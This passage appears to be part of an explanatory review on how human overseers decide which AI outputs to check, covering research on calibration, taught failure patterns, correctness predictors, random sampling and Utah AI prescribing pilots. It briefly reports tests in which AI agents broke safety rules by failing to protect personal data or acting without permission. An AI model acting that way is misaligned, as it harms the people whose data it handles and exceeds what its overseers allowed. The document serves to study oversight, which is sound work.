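Agarwal and colleagues identified two errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same X-ray. For example, suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the image, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's each put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour. If the two readings are independent, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both simply reflect the same ambiguous shadow, the second reading adds no information, and the probability is still 75%.

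The same reasoning applies to any overseer who feels reassured when a system agrees with them. People and models often fail on the same items. Agreement is least informative on those items, because an overseer who has made the same mistake as the system will take its wrong answer as confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

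### Developers' forecasts of time saved

Experienced programmers have also misjudged how AI affects their work, although the best-known evidence concerns time rather than errors. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

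The trial suggests that people who know their work well, and have just spent hours using a tool on it, can still be wrong about whether the tool helped. It doesn't measure how well developers predict the AI's errors, because a developer can lose time without letting through any wrong output, for example by checking and rewriting everything the AI produces.

The slowdown itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included a small slowdown. The true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial rather than risk having to do them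 without AI, and others declined to take part. Becker and colleagues therefore call the results very weak evidence about the size of the change.

AI tools have improved further since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a program took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

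The second trial also hints that developers may have had some ability to tell which tasks AI would speed up more, even if they misjudged by how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in a blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated that AI sped up the work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. But developers withheld many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so this comparison is as uncertain as the rest of the trial.

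### Recognising an error and knowing where to look

How many errors an overseer catches depends on how many are in the outputs they choose to check and what share of those they recognise. Expertise could improve either, but the case that it helps overseers recognise errors is much stronger. A tax lawyer will notice an invented rule that a layperson would accept. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people without subject knowledge did slightly worse than the model when they overruled it.

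It is less clear that experts know better than novices where to look for errors. The scientists in *SciPredict* gave useful difficulty ratings, but only after attempting the questions. Tullis and Feder's students got worse at judging difficulty for others once they had memorised the answers. None of these experiments tested the question directly by having experts and novices rank the same outputs by risk before reading the answers.

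The earlier example of 50 errors in 1,000 outputs shows how the two abilities combine. Suppose a novice and an expert each have time to check 200 outputs, and the novice recognises 60% of the errors they read while the expert recognises 90%. These rates are the two ends of the range in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, if every error that people didn't accept counts as caught.

| How they choose what to check | Errors among the 200 outputs | Errors the novice catches | Errors the expert catches |
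|---|---|---|---|
| By a misleading cue | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| At random | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| By a valid cue | 20 | 12 | 18 |

When they check the same outputs, the expert catches 50% more errors than the novice. But an expert who follows the misleading cue catches fewer errors than a novice who checks at random, and a novice with the valid cue catches more than an expert without one. The expert may also take longer to discover that a cue is misleading, because they recognise nearly every error they see. If they find only four in 200 outputs, they could easily conclude that the system is better than it is.

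## Can people be taught where a system fails?

A novice with a good cue can catch more errors than an expert without one, so it seems worth telling overseers where a system fails instead of waiting for them to find out. The few experiments that have tried this had mixed results. People can fairly easily learn a rule such as "this model is bad at arithmetic", but they don't always use it when judging a particular case, and they sometimes apply it where it doesn't fit.

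### Knowing a rule and using it

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to stop people from relying on misleading cues, such as font size, to predict what they would remember. Simple warnings mostly fail, including those about font size. According to *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, warnings have worked in two studies that gave participants detailed, individually tailored information, which is hard to do on a large scale.

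In *Cue Learning in Metamemory*, Navarro Báez (2024) tested whether feedback would work better. Participants studied 40 words and, after each one, estimated how likely they were to recall it. Half the words were in large type and half in small. An on-screen note marked the half that would appear again before the test. Seeing a word twice greatly improved recall, while type size made little or no difference. Yet participants' estimates depended on type size and hardly at all on whether the word would appear again. Everyone completed three rounds, each with new words, and some got feedback after each round.

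The first experiment divided 156 students into four groups. One group saw which words they had recalled, sorted by type size and number of appearances. Another saw the same lists with their own estimates beside each word. A third saw the average results of earlier participants and a warning that many of them had misjudged both of these cues. The last group got no feedback but used the cues no worse than the others. In a second experiment with 80 people, Navarro Báez gave one group all of this feedback at once, and it didn't help.

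In a third experiment, with 77 people, Navarro Báez added a written explanation that large words stand out and seem easy to learn, but that size doesn't usually affect recall. In it, she advised participants to consider how often they would see a word. They also answered questions about what the feedback showed. By the third round, these participants finally gave higher estimates for words they would see twice. The rank correlation between their estimates and what they recalled rose from 0.28 to 0.44, compared with a rise from 0.21 to 0.30 in the group without feedback. Navarro Báez concluded that practice and feedback are not enough without an in-depth explanation.

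A fourth experiment overturned that conclusion. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, the 2026 published version of this work, reports that 121 students got either no feedback, the explanation with other people's average results, or the explanation with both those averages and their own results. By the third round, all three groups were giving somewhat more weight to the second appearance, and the explanation made no detectable difference. Practice alone seems to have helped a little. But on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, a second appearance still had an effect of 0.89 on recall and only 0.10 on estimates.

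After each round, between 73% and 90% of the participants who saw their own results said they had remembered more of the words they studied twice. Yet even those who were right about this used the cue no better than people who had received no feedback. This may be because a belief affects a judgment only if it comes to mind when the judgment is made. Similarly, an overseer could correctly describe a system's weaknesses but still check whatever looks hard.

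Correcting beliefs sometimes helps. In *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, Schaper and Bayen partly corrected a different illusion, about how well people will remember where information came from.

People also seem to learn more readily when they judge something other than their own memory. Navarro Báez describes studies in which people predicted the share price of a fictional company, or used an automated aid to decide whether aircraft on a simulated radar screen were hostile. Participants improved when researchers told them how the cues or the aid worked. Telling people only the outcomes has generally been less effective.

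An AI system's errors are also outside the overseer's mind, so people may learn to forecast them more easily than they learn to forecast their own memory. But overseers judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels to them, just as the participants felt that large words were easy to learn. If such feelings are what make memory estimates so hard to correct, overseers may also find it hard to disregard their own sense of difficulty.

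### Finding failures worth teaching

Before anyone can teach overseers where a system fails, someone has to find out. Researchers have developed a method for doing this largely automatically, which Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out in stages. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the system on questions with known answers, and separate the ones it got right from the ones it got wrong.
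2. Look for groups of similar questions that it often gets wrong.
3. Describe in plain words what the questions in each group have in common, such as "linear equations in one variable".
4. Turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and let people practise applying it.
5. Test whether people now make better decisions about when to use the system.

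A description of this kind is a failure pattern. Most systems have too many weaknesses for anyone to remember them all, so Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing which to teach. If W is the set of outputs the system got wrong, C is the set it got right, and G is the group in question, then

coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones.

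Suppose a system extracts payment terms from 1,000 contracts and gets 50 of them wrong. An analyst finds three groups of contracts, some overlapping, that might be worth teaching overseers about. An overseer has time to check 200 contracts, starts with one group, and checks other contracts at random if any time is left. The last column of the table shows how many errors the overseer would find on average by starting with each group.

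| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Errors found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a payment table | 20 | 40 | 40% | 0.50 | 24 |
| Contracts longer than ten pages | 40 | 560 | 80% | 0.07 | 13 |
| Contracts with handwritten changes | 4 | 1 | 8% | 4.00 | 13 |

Checking 200 contracts at random would find 10 errors. Most of the errors are in long contracts, but most contracts are long, so being told to watch for them helps only slightly. The system nearly always fails on handwritten changes, but these are too rare to account for many of the errors. Payment tables are the best pattern to teach because they account for a reasonable share of the errors and the system fails on them reasonably often.

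The right minimum for each measure depends on the use. Stringham and colleagues mostly require an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the system gets at least one in three of the group's questions wrong. They point out that in medical diagnosis, a group with one wrong answer in four might still be worth warning about.

### From descriptions to better decisions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) carried out the whole process, from finding the groups to testing people, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants had to work out on their own where an AI system made mistakes, and only half described the patterns correctly. Those who did then performed significantly better. This suggested that more people would benefit if software wrote the descriptions.

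The software, called IntegrAI, converts each item into a list of numbers so that similar items end up close together. It then looks for neighbourhoods of items where people should change how they use the AI. This requires a record of when people already rely on the AI and when the AI is right, because a neighbourhood full of AI errors isn't worth teaching if people already ignore the AI there. A language model describes each neighbourhood, then revises the description after comparing it with counterexamples, such as similar items outside the neighbourhood.

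Mozannar and colleagues tested the resulting lessons on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in noisy pictures of roads, with advice from an image-recognition system. The lessons raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by 5.2%. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects with help from GPT-3.5, and the lessons had no effect. Skipping the lesson and instead showing people advice beside each question on whether to use the AI made them less accurate.

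Cabrera, Perer and Hong had more success in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They told people how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of items when spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Across studies with 225 participants, these descriptions could make people more accurate, partly by helping them notice the AI's failures and partly by encouraging them to rely on it where it did well. However, Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI systems and the descriptions were simulated. Researchers who invent a system's errors can describe them exactly, which they can't do for a real language model.

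### Why the lessons failed for a language model

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons about GPT-3.5 had failed. The model might have had no failure patterns worth teaching, the software might have described those patterns badly, or the researchers might have measured the wrong thing.

GPT-3.5's errors did have patterns, so a lack of patterns was not the problem. On the same set of questions, its error ratio was above 0.5 in all five mathematics subjects and in two of the health subjects, which contained 36.7% of its errors on health. Stringham and colleagues also used 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it tests. Five of these skills met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors on these problems.

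Some of these patterns would not help someone decide what to check. If a model is bad at every branch of mathematics, people can learn to distrust it on mathematics in general. That helps a student choose which homework to do without the model, but it doesn't help an overseer who reviews only mathematics decide what to check first.

The descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods could rediscover known patterns in models' errors. The simplest was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Another model then scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simple method averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions, while IntegrAI never scored above 3.3. A third method scored 4.5 on GPT-3.5's mathematics errors but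 only 1.7 on its health errors.

A description of a model's failures can get a middling score and still teach overseers nothing useful. IntegrAI scored 3 for describing the model's trouble with abstract algebra as trouble with complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning. Someone who read this would probably check whatever looked complicated, as they would have done anyway. The scores also measure only whether a method found the known patterns. They don't count any false patterns it produced, which could lead overseers to check the wrong things.

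Mozannar and colleagues' measure could also miss a successful lesson. They measured how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help, which depends on what people know as well as on whether they recognise the AI's weak spots. Suppose a model gets 40% of abstract algebra questions right, and a user who knows no algebra can only guess among four options. If the lesson teaches the user to ignore the model on algebra, their accuracy will fall from 40% to 25%, even though they correctly forecast that the model would probably fail.

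### Better forecasts, with some doubts

Stringham and colleagues tested people's forecasts directly. For each of 20 questions, 20 people said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and judged the same questions again. The descriptions were the ones IntegrAI had produced for Mozannar and colleagues, so any difference between the two studies' results would come from the measure and not from better teaching material.

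Of the 20 participants, 18 made better forecasts after the lesson, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (p = 0.0009). Those without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11. But some participants still did badly after the lesson, and one judged only a quarter of the questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues did not measure how accurately people answered questions with the AI, so the study does not show whether better forecasts led to better answers.

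Part of the gain may come from the scoring. The researchers included five questions that matched none of the guidelines, and the correct response to these was apparently "uncertain". No one got these questions right before the lesson, when they had no guidelines to compare them with. Afterwards, participants got 63% right. If these were five of the 20 questions, this change alone would add about 16 percentage points to the average score, so little of the gain would come from knowing where the model fails.

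The experiment also had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without a lesson. In the memory research, such a group showed that the improvement probably came from practice rather than the explanation. Practice is less likely to have caused the improvement here because participants got no feedback on the test questions, but a comparison group would have shown whether it did.

The participants, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, were also easier to teach than most people. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but in a pilot with six people, they trusted only two to have understood the task, despite attempts to rewrite the instructions. A company that trains hundreds of busy employees might have similar trouble.

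### When a lesson spreads too far

The lesson's effect also varied widely by topic. Forecasts improved greatly where a guideline named the topic. Participants judged 60% of the elementary mathematics questions correctly before the lesson and 92% after it. Forecasts got worse on four topics that the guidelines didn't mention.

| Subject | Correct forecasts before the lesson | Correct forecasts after the lesson |
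|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The number of failures participants forecast fell most on questions about moral scenarios, from 16 before the lesson to three afterwards. Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants had learned that the model does well at sociology and assumed that moral questions were similar. This kind of mistake is especially worrying because it makes overseers less suspicious of outputs that deserve suspicion.

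Participants also seem to have applied warnings too broadly. After learning that the model often fails at questions involving calculation, many expected it to fail at statistics and machine learning, where it usually succeeded. Such mistakes lead people to check answers unnecessarily, but don't make them overconfident in the model.

Warning people about some tasks might make them less careful about all the others. This experiment can't confirm that, because participants learned about strengths and weaknesses together. The clearest loss of vigilance came from a reassurance, while the warnings mainly made people suspicious of too much. Teaching only weaknesses may therefore be safer than teaching both, although none of these studies compared the two approaches.

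Even so, a good warning can do harm if people treat it as complete. In the contract example, 30 of the 50 errors are in contracts without payment tables, so a warning about payment tables would miss them. Guidelines could reduce this risk by stating what share of the errors they cover.

### Changing how the system presents itself

Another approach is to weaken people's assumption that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and let them learn the real pattern themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux tried this by changing how they presented an AI system. Half of the 117 participants saw it presented as "Morgan", an assistant with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw the same system as a "black box", with no name and no suggestion of a person behind it.

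Participants then decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to the AI or to a randomly chosen person, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Coloured borders marked half the problems as grade-school level and half as high-school level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

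The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Of those who had worked with Morgan, 55% chose this, compared with 73% of those who had worked with the black box. Another 34% of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Giving everything to the AI would have been only a little worse, getting about 13.2 of the 20 problems right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

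The fall in over-adoption is the firmer result because it also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people. In that sample, the black box did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so they added the school levels for the second sample. The improvement in best choices appeared only in this second, smaller sample, where it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

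Participants who saw the black box also started with lower expectations of the AI, which explains some of the difference in over-adoption, but the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for this. After the 60 decisions, the black-box group's estimates for the two kinds of problem were less closely linked than those of participants who had worked with Morgan. The black-box group seem to have become more willing to believe that a system could be good at one kind of problem without being better at the other.

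The experiment made the pattern easy to learn because coloured borders marked each kind of problem and participants got feedback on every decision. Few overseers have either of these aids. Still, a developer can remove a name and a typing effect without knowing where the system fails, and doesn't have to redo this work whenever the model changes.

### Lessons that go out of date

Lessons about specific failures need to be redone when the system changes. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills above Stringham and colleagues' threshold, but the stronger GPT-4o had only one. An overseer who had learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o would be following at least four outdated guidelines. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem when a system was updated.

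There also seems to be less to teach about stronger models. GPT-4o's one remaining skill accounted for 11.2% of its errors, while GPT-3.5's five accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Someone who caught every GPT-4o error in that one skill would still miss almost 89% of the model's errors. Among three Claude 3 models that Stringham and colleagues tested, the most capable had four skills above the threshold and the other two had seven each. A shorter list is at least easier to remember. But the problems were grouped by the labels they came with, so a model's errors may also follow patterns that cut across those groups.

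For someone choosing what to check, a fixed threshold makes the decline look worse than it is. Suppose a much better system gets 100 of 10,000 outputs wrong, and 50 of those errors are in a group of 500. The group's ratio of wrong to right outputs is 50/450, or 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.5. Yet checking the group would find 50 errors, while checking 500 outputs at random would find about 5. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that very accurate models may need lower thresholds.

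Guidelines of this kind would be harder to teach, because an overseer who followed one would find no error nine times out of ten. Players of the Marvin game hardly learned from noisy errors, and an overseer who gets less feedback than they did could easily conclude that the guideline was wrong and stop using it. For overseers to keep trusting it, the guideline would have to include how often to expect an error, and software would have to keep measuring whether that figure was still accurate.

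## Can checking be directed without relying on human intuition?

Software that keeps measuring where a system fails could also pick the outputs for people to check, so that nobody has to remember guidelines or guess where the errors are. The simplest way is to sort outputs by the system's confidence in each one. The software could also use a second model trained on the system's past errors, or a published profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. Or it could pick outputs at random, which requires no theory of where the system fails.

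### Asking the system how sure it is

A system's own confidence is easy to collect. Most of the overconfident models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* could still predict, to some degree, which programming tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models seemed to be improving. The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before making its forecast. The results may therefore differ for models as people now use them.

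A model's confidence can become a worse guide during a long task. In another experiment from the same study, ten models worked on about 500 software problems and estimated their chance of success after every step. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident about problems they went on to solve, but they slowly grew confident about the others too, so their estimates separated successes from failures less well late in a task than at the start. Several of them separated the two better again when asked to review their finished work, so an overseer should probably ask for an estimate then rather than just before the end.

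Models also assign more confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models' confidence in each possible answer to multiple-choice questions. The same answer appeared either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Only one of the four options could be right, so the confidence in all four should have added up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

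The remedy is to present the system's answer as if the user had written it, then ask the system how likely the answer is to be right. This improved calibration without retraining. It is less clear how much it would help an overseer decide what to check first, because the models' confidence was higher for answers presented as their own, whether those answers were right or wrong. But the difference was largest for some wrong answers, which got almost no confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Presenting those answers as the user's might lead an overseer to check them sooner.

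### Training a separate predictor

Another model may be a better judge of an answer than the model that wrote it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained such a judge in three steps:

1. Give a system thousands of questions with known answers, and record each question, the system's response, and whether it was right.
2. Train a second model on these records to read a question and a response and say "yes" if the response is right or "no" if it is wrong.
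3. For each new output, use the probability that the second model gives to "yes" as a score, and check the outputs with the lowest scores first.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the records of eight systems answering questions on academic and professional subjects. They then compared Qwen3-8B's AUC with the AUC of each system's own confidence.

| System being checked | Its own confidence | Predictor trained only on this system | Predictor trained on eight systems |
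|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (one of the eight) | 0.58 | – | 0.85 |
| Phi-3-mini (not one of the eight) | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B (not one of the eight) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The predictor helped most with systems whose own confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, 200 checks in a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors would find about 14 errors with an AUC of 0.58 and about 35 with an AUC of 0.85. The predictor is also fast, taking about an eighth of a second per output.

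To find out what the model had learned, Xiao and colleagues trained versions of it on less information. A version given only the question can learn which kinds of question a system tends to get wrong. One that is also given the chosen answer can use its own knowledge of the subject, and one given the full response can use the wording too. Each addition made the predictions more accurate. Wording misled the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, but it helped a model trained on thousands of examples of how systems write when they are wrong.

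Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. Their better evidence is that Qwen2.5-72B, after reading Llama 3 70B's responses, predicted which were right more accurately than Llama did. When both models saw only the questions, they predicted Llama's results about equally well, with around 78% accuracy. This tie is weak evidence because Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so always predicting success would be as accurate.

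A predictor that uses only the question, not the response, is called an assessor, a term that Xiao and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed. It can therefore make a forecast before the system responds. A manager could use that forecast to send a task to a different system or to a person, or to decide which kinds of work can skip review.

An assessor can flag a task as risky without giving a reason that a person could check. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, proposes 18 scales to address this, each measuring how much a task demands of one general capability. Written rubrics explain how to rate a task in terms that people can understand and apply. Systems also get ability levels, and an assessor predicts success from a task's demand levels and a rating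 of how hard the answer is to guess.

The demand levels don't depend on how well any group of people does. For example, people might find adding forty numbers as hard as naming an obscure capital city, but the addition mostly demands sustained care, while naming the capital mostly demands knowledge. A single level of human difficulty, like the one in Dreyfuss and Raux's model, can't distinguish the two tasks. Ratings of what each task demands could distinguish them, and could also explain why a system that has read most of the internet fails only at the addition.

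### Publishing what a system is good and bad at

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the index of jaggedness, also suggest publishing the profile behind it. This chart shows how far a system is above or below the human average on each kind of task, in units of the spread among humans. In their illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 2.0 units above the expert average in competition mathematics but 1.0 below the human average on visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro is 2.3 above the expert average in mathematics and 0.5 above the human average on the puzzles. Developers could include the chart in a model's documentation, or the model could warn users when a request falls in a weak area.

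An overseer could easily misread such a chart, because a model can do better than people and still be unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro's result on the visual puzzles was above average, but it still got 25% of them wrong. A profile that gave the error rate itself would be more useful for choosing what to check.

Choosing the categories is also hard. Frameworks from human psychology have ten to twenty, which is few enough to display, but a lawyer can't tell from a score for "memory" how well a system summarises contracts. Lists of practical skills are closer to real work, but one European list has about 14,000 entries.

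Broad categories can leave out most of what an overseer needs to know. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave language models 316 prediction tasks based on 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. A typical task was to predict the value in one column from the values in the others. For GPT-4o mini, knowing which table a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in performance. Many tables contained some tasks with an AUC above 0.9 and others below 0.5. This is partly because some columns are harder for anyone to predict, and after an adjustment for that, the table explained 53%. The model did better in some subjects than others, but a user who knew only the subject would still have had little idea how well it would do on a particular task.

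Morris and colleagues present profiles as a proposal and have not tested whether they help. They acknowledge that profiles might confuse users.

### Checking at random

Confidence scores, predictors and profiles all depend on some idea of where the errors are. If that idea is wrong, an overseer who checks only the flagged outputs won't find out. Random checks solve this problem, but they find few errors when errors are rare, so it makes sense to combine them with a predictor.

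Suppose an overseer has time to check 200 outputs from the earlier batch of 1,000, which contains 50 errors. They check the 150 outputs that a predictor ranks as riskiest, 20% of which are wrong, and find 30 errors. The remaining 20 errors are among the other 850 outputs. The overseer checks 50 of those outputs at random and will find 1.2 errors on average.

The 50 random checks let the overseer estimate how many errors the predictor has missed. If one of the 50 is wrong, the best estimate is that 2% of the 850 are wrong, or 17 outputs. The drawback is that random checks find fewer errors. With the bell-curve assumption, this predictor has an AUC of about 0.84, and spending the last 50 checks on the next-riskiest outputs would have found about four errors, roughly three more than the random sample.

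That estimate is very imprecise. The table shows the most likely results, with a 95% confidence interval for each. (Intervals calculated in this way contain the true number at least 95% of the time.)

| Errors found in the 50 random checks | Chance of this result | Best estimate of errors in the 850 outputs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 | 0 to 58 |
| 1 | 38% | 17 | 1 to 88 |
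| 2 | 22% | 34 | 5 to 114 |

An overseer who finds one error can't tell whether the predictor caught nearly all the errors or missed most of them. Nearly a third of the time, the overseer will find no errors, which could easily convince them that the unflagged outputs are safe.

The estimate improves if the overseer keeps a record. After ten such batches, they will have made 500 random checks and found about 12 errors, which gives an interval of roughly 11 to 35 errors among the 850 unflagged outputs in each batch. This is precise enough to show that the predictor catches a large share of the errors but misses some. However, it assumes that neither the system nor the work changed during the ten batches.

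### A schedule set by the number of cases

Some organisations decide how much to check by how many cases a system has handled. In a one-year pilot in Utah, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in Becker's Hospital Review that physicians review its work in three stages:

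- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the middle stage slightly differently, as covering 500 patients with daily reviews.

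This schedule doesn't require anyone to guess which patients the system will get wrong. The strictest checks come first, when the physicians know least about the system, and they prevent harm rather than just detect it. Five hundred reviews are also enough to notice common problems. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At a 4% disagreement rate, reviewers in the pilot would see about four disagreements in the first 100 patients and 20 in the first 500.

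These checks provide less assurance about rare problems. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper limit). After 500 patients without one, that limit falls to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. The stages, as reported, also change with the number of patients rather than with what the reviewers find. A rule based on results would keep physicians approving every prescription until the error rate was low enough.

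Reviewers also learn much less from the same number of cases when a system does more varied work. Another Utah pilot lets a system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. That is more than twice as many patients as in the first two stages of the acne pilot, but if each patient renews one drug, there are only six or seven patients per drug on average. Reviewers could learn the overall error rate without finding out which drugs to worry about.

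The weekly sample in the acne pilot could work like the 50 random checks if physicians draw it at random. If they pick the cases that look hard, they will learn little about the rest.

### New kinds of task

Any method that learns from past results may fail when the work changes. Xiao and colleagues tested this by applying their predictor, trained on academic questions, to trivia. It still ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with an AUC of 0.90, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the trivia-trained one. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 3 points.

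This is encouraging for an overseer who only needs to know what to check first. But both sets consisted of factual questions, and a bigger change might have disturbed the ranking too. Recalibrating also required roughly 700 answers already marked as right or wrong, which would take 14 weeks to collect at 50 random checks a week.

A system's own confidence may be least useful on the tasks it does badly, which are the ones an overseer most needs to check. Ren and colleagues found that confidence separated right from wrong predictions best on tasks the model was already good at, with an AUC that ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 across tasks. A model's rating of its own skill at a new task didn't reliably predict how well it would do. The spread of its predictions was sometimes a better sign, since a model that gives nearly the same answer in every case probably hasn't found anything to base its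 answers on. An overseer could check the spread before deploying a system, without knowing the correct answers, although Ren and colleagues don't recommend this as a substitute for proper testing when the stakes are high.

Random checks find errors on new tasks without adjustment, but slowly. Suppose that 50 of the 850 unflagged outputs each week are now of a new kind, that the system gets half of these wrong, and that the predictor ranks them all as safe. The 50 random checks will find about 2.6 errors a week instead of 1.2. Nobody would notice the difference in a single week, but after four weeks the total would be about ten errors instead of five, which should be enough to make someone investigate. An overseer who knows about the new kind of task can find out sooner by reserving some of the random checks for those outputs.

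### Rare and severe errors

Random checks usually miss rare errors. If one unflagged output in the batch contains a disastrous mistake, 50 random checks have a 6% chance of including it. To be 95% confident that such mistakes occur in fewer than one output in 1,000, an overseer would have to check about 3,000 random outputs without finding any. At 50 a week, that takes more than a year, and the system will probably have changed by then.

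A trained predictor won't necessarily do better. It learns from examples, and thousands of records may contain only two or three of the worst kind of mistake. A wrong digit in a postcode also counts as much in training as a wrong digit in a dose, unless someone weights errors by severity.

Severe errors aren't always rare. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes tests by Rabanser and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents sometimes broke safety rules, for instance by failing to protect personal data or acting without permission. GPT-5.5 committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. At those rates, someone who checked 50 random tasks would almost certainly find at least one such violation.

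When severe errors are rare, it makes more sense to choose which answers to check by how much harm an error would do than by how likely it is. A pharmacist could review every prescription for a drug that is dangerous in the wrong dose, however confident the system was. People are probably better at judging harm than at forecasting errors, since a pharmacist knows what a wrong dose does to a patient even if they don't know when a language model will get one wrong. Ranking answers partly by severity also worked well in *Risk Is Not Review Value*.

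The alternative is to make the worst errors impossible. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla's system can only choose from treatments that physicians have approved in advance, and it doesn't offer oral medication. It may still pick the wrong cream, but it can't prescribe a dangerous treatment that isn't on the approved list.

### When people ignore the flags

Good flags don't help if people ignore them. Even with the fairly accurate predictor in the example, four out of five flagged outputs are fine. An overseer who has read ten good outputs in a row may start to skim, or go back to checking whatever looks hard. Advice beside each question didn't help people in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment. Schulz and colleagues' word-learning experiment suggests that people don't always act on what they know about difficulty.

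Published profiles are the most vulnerable to this problem, because the overseer has to read the profile, remember it, and work out which category each output belongs to. Random checks are easy to skip because about 49 in 50 find nothing, so they feel pointless, and a busy team will be tempted to drop them first.

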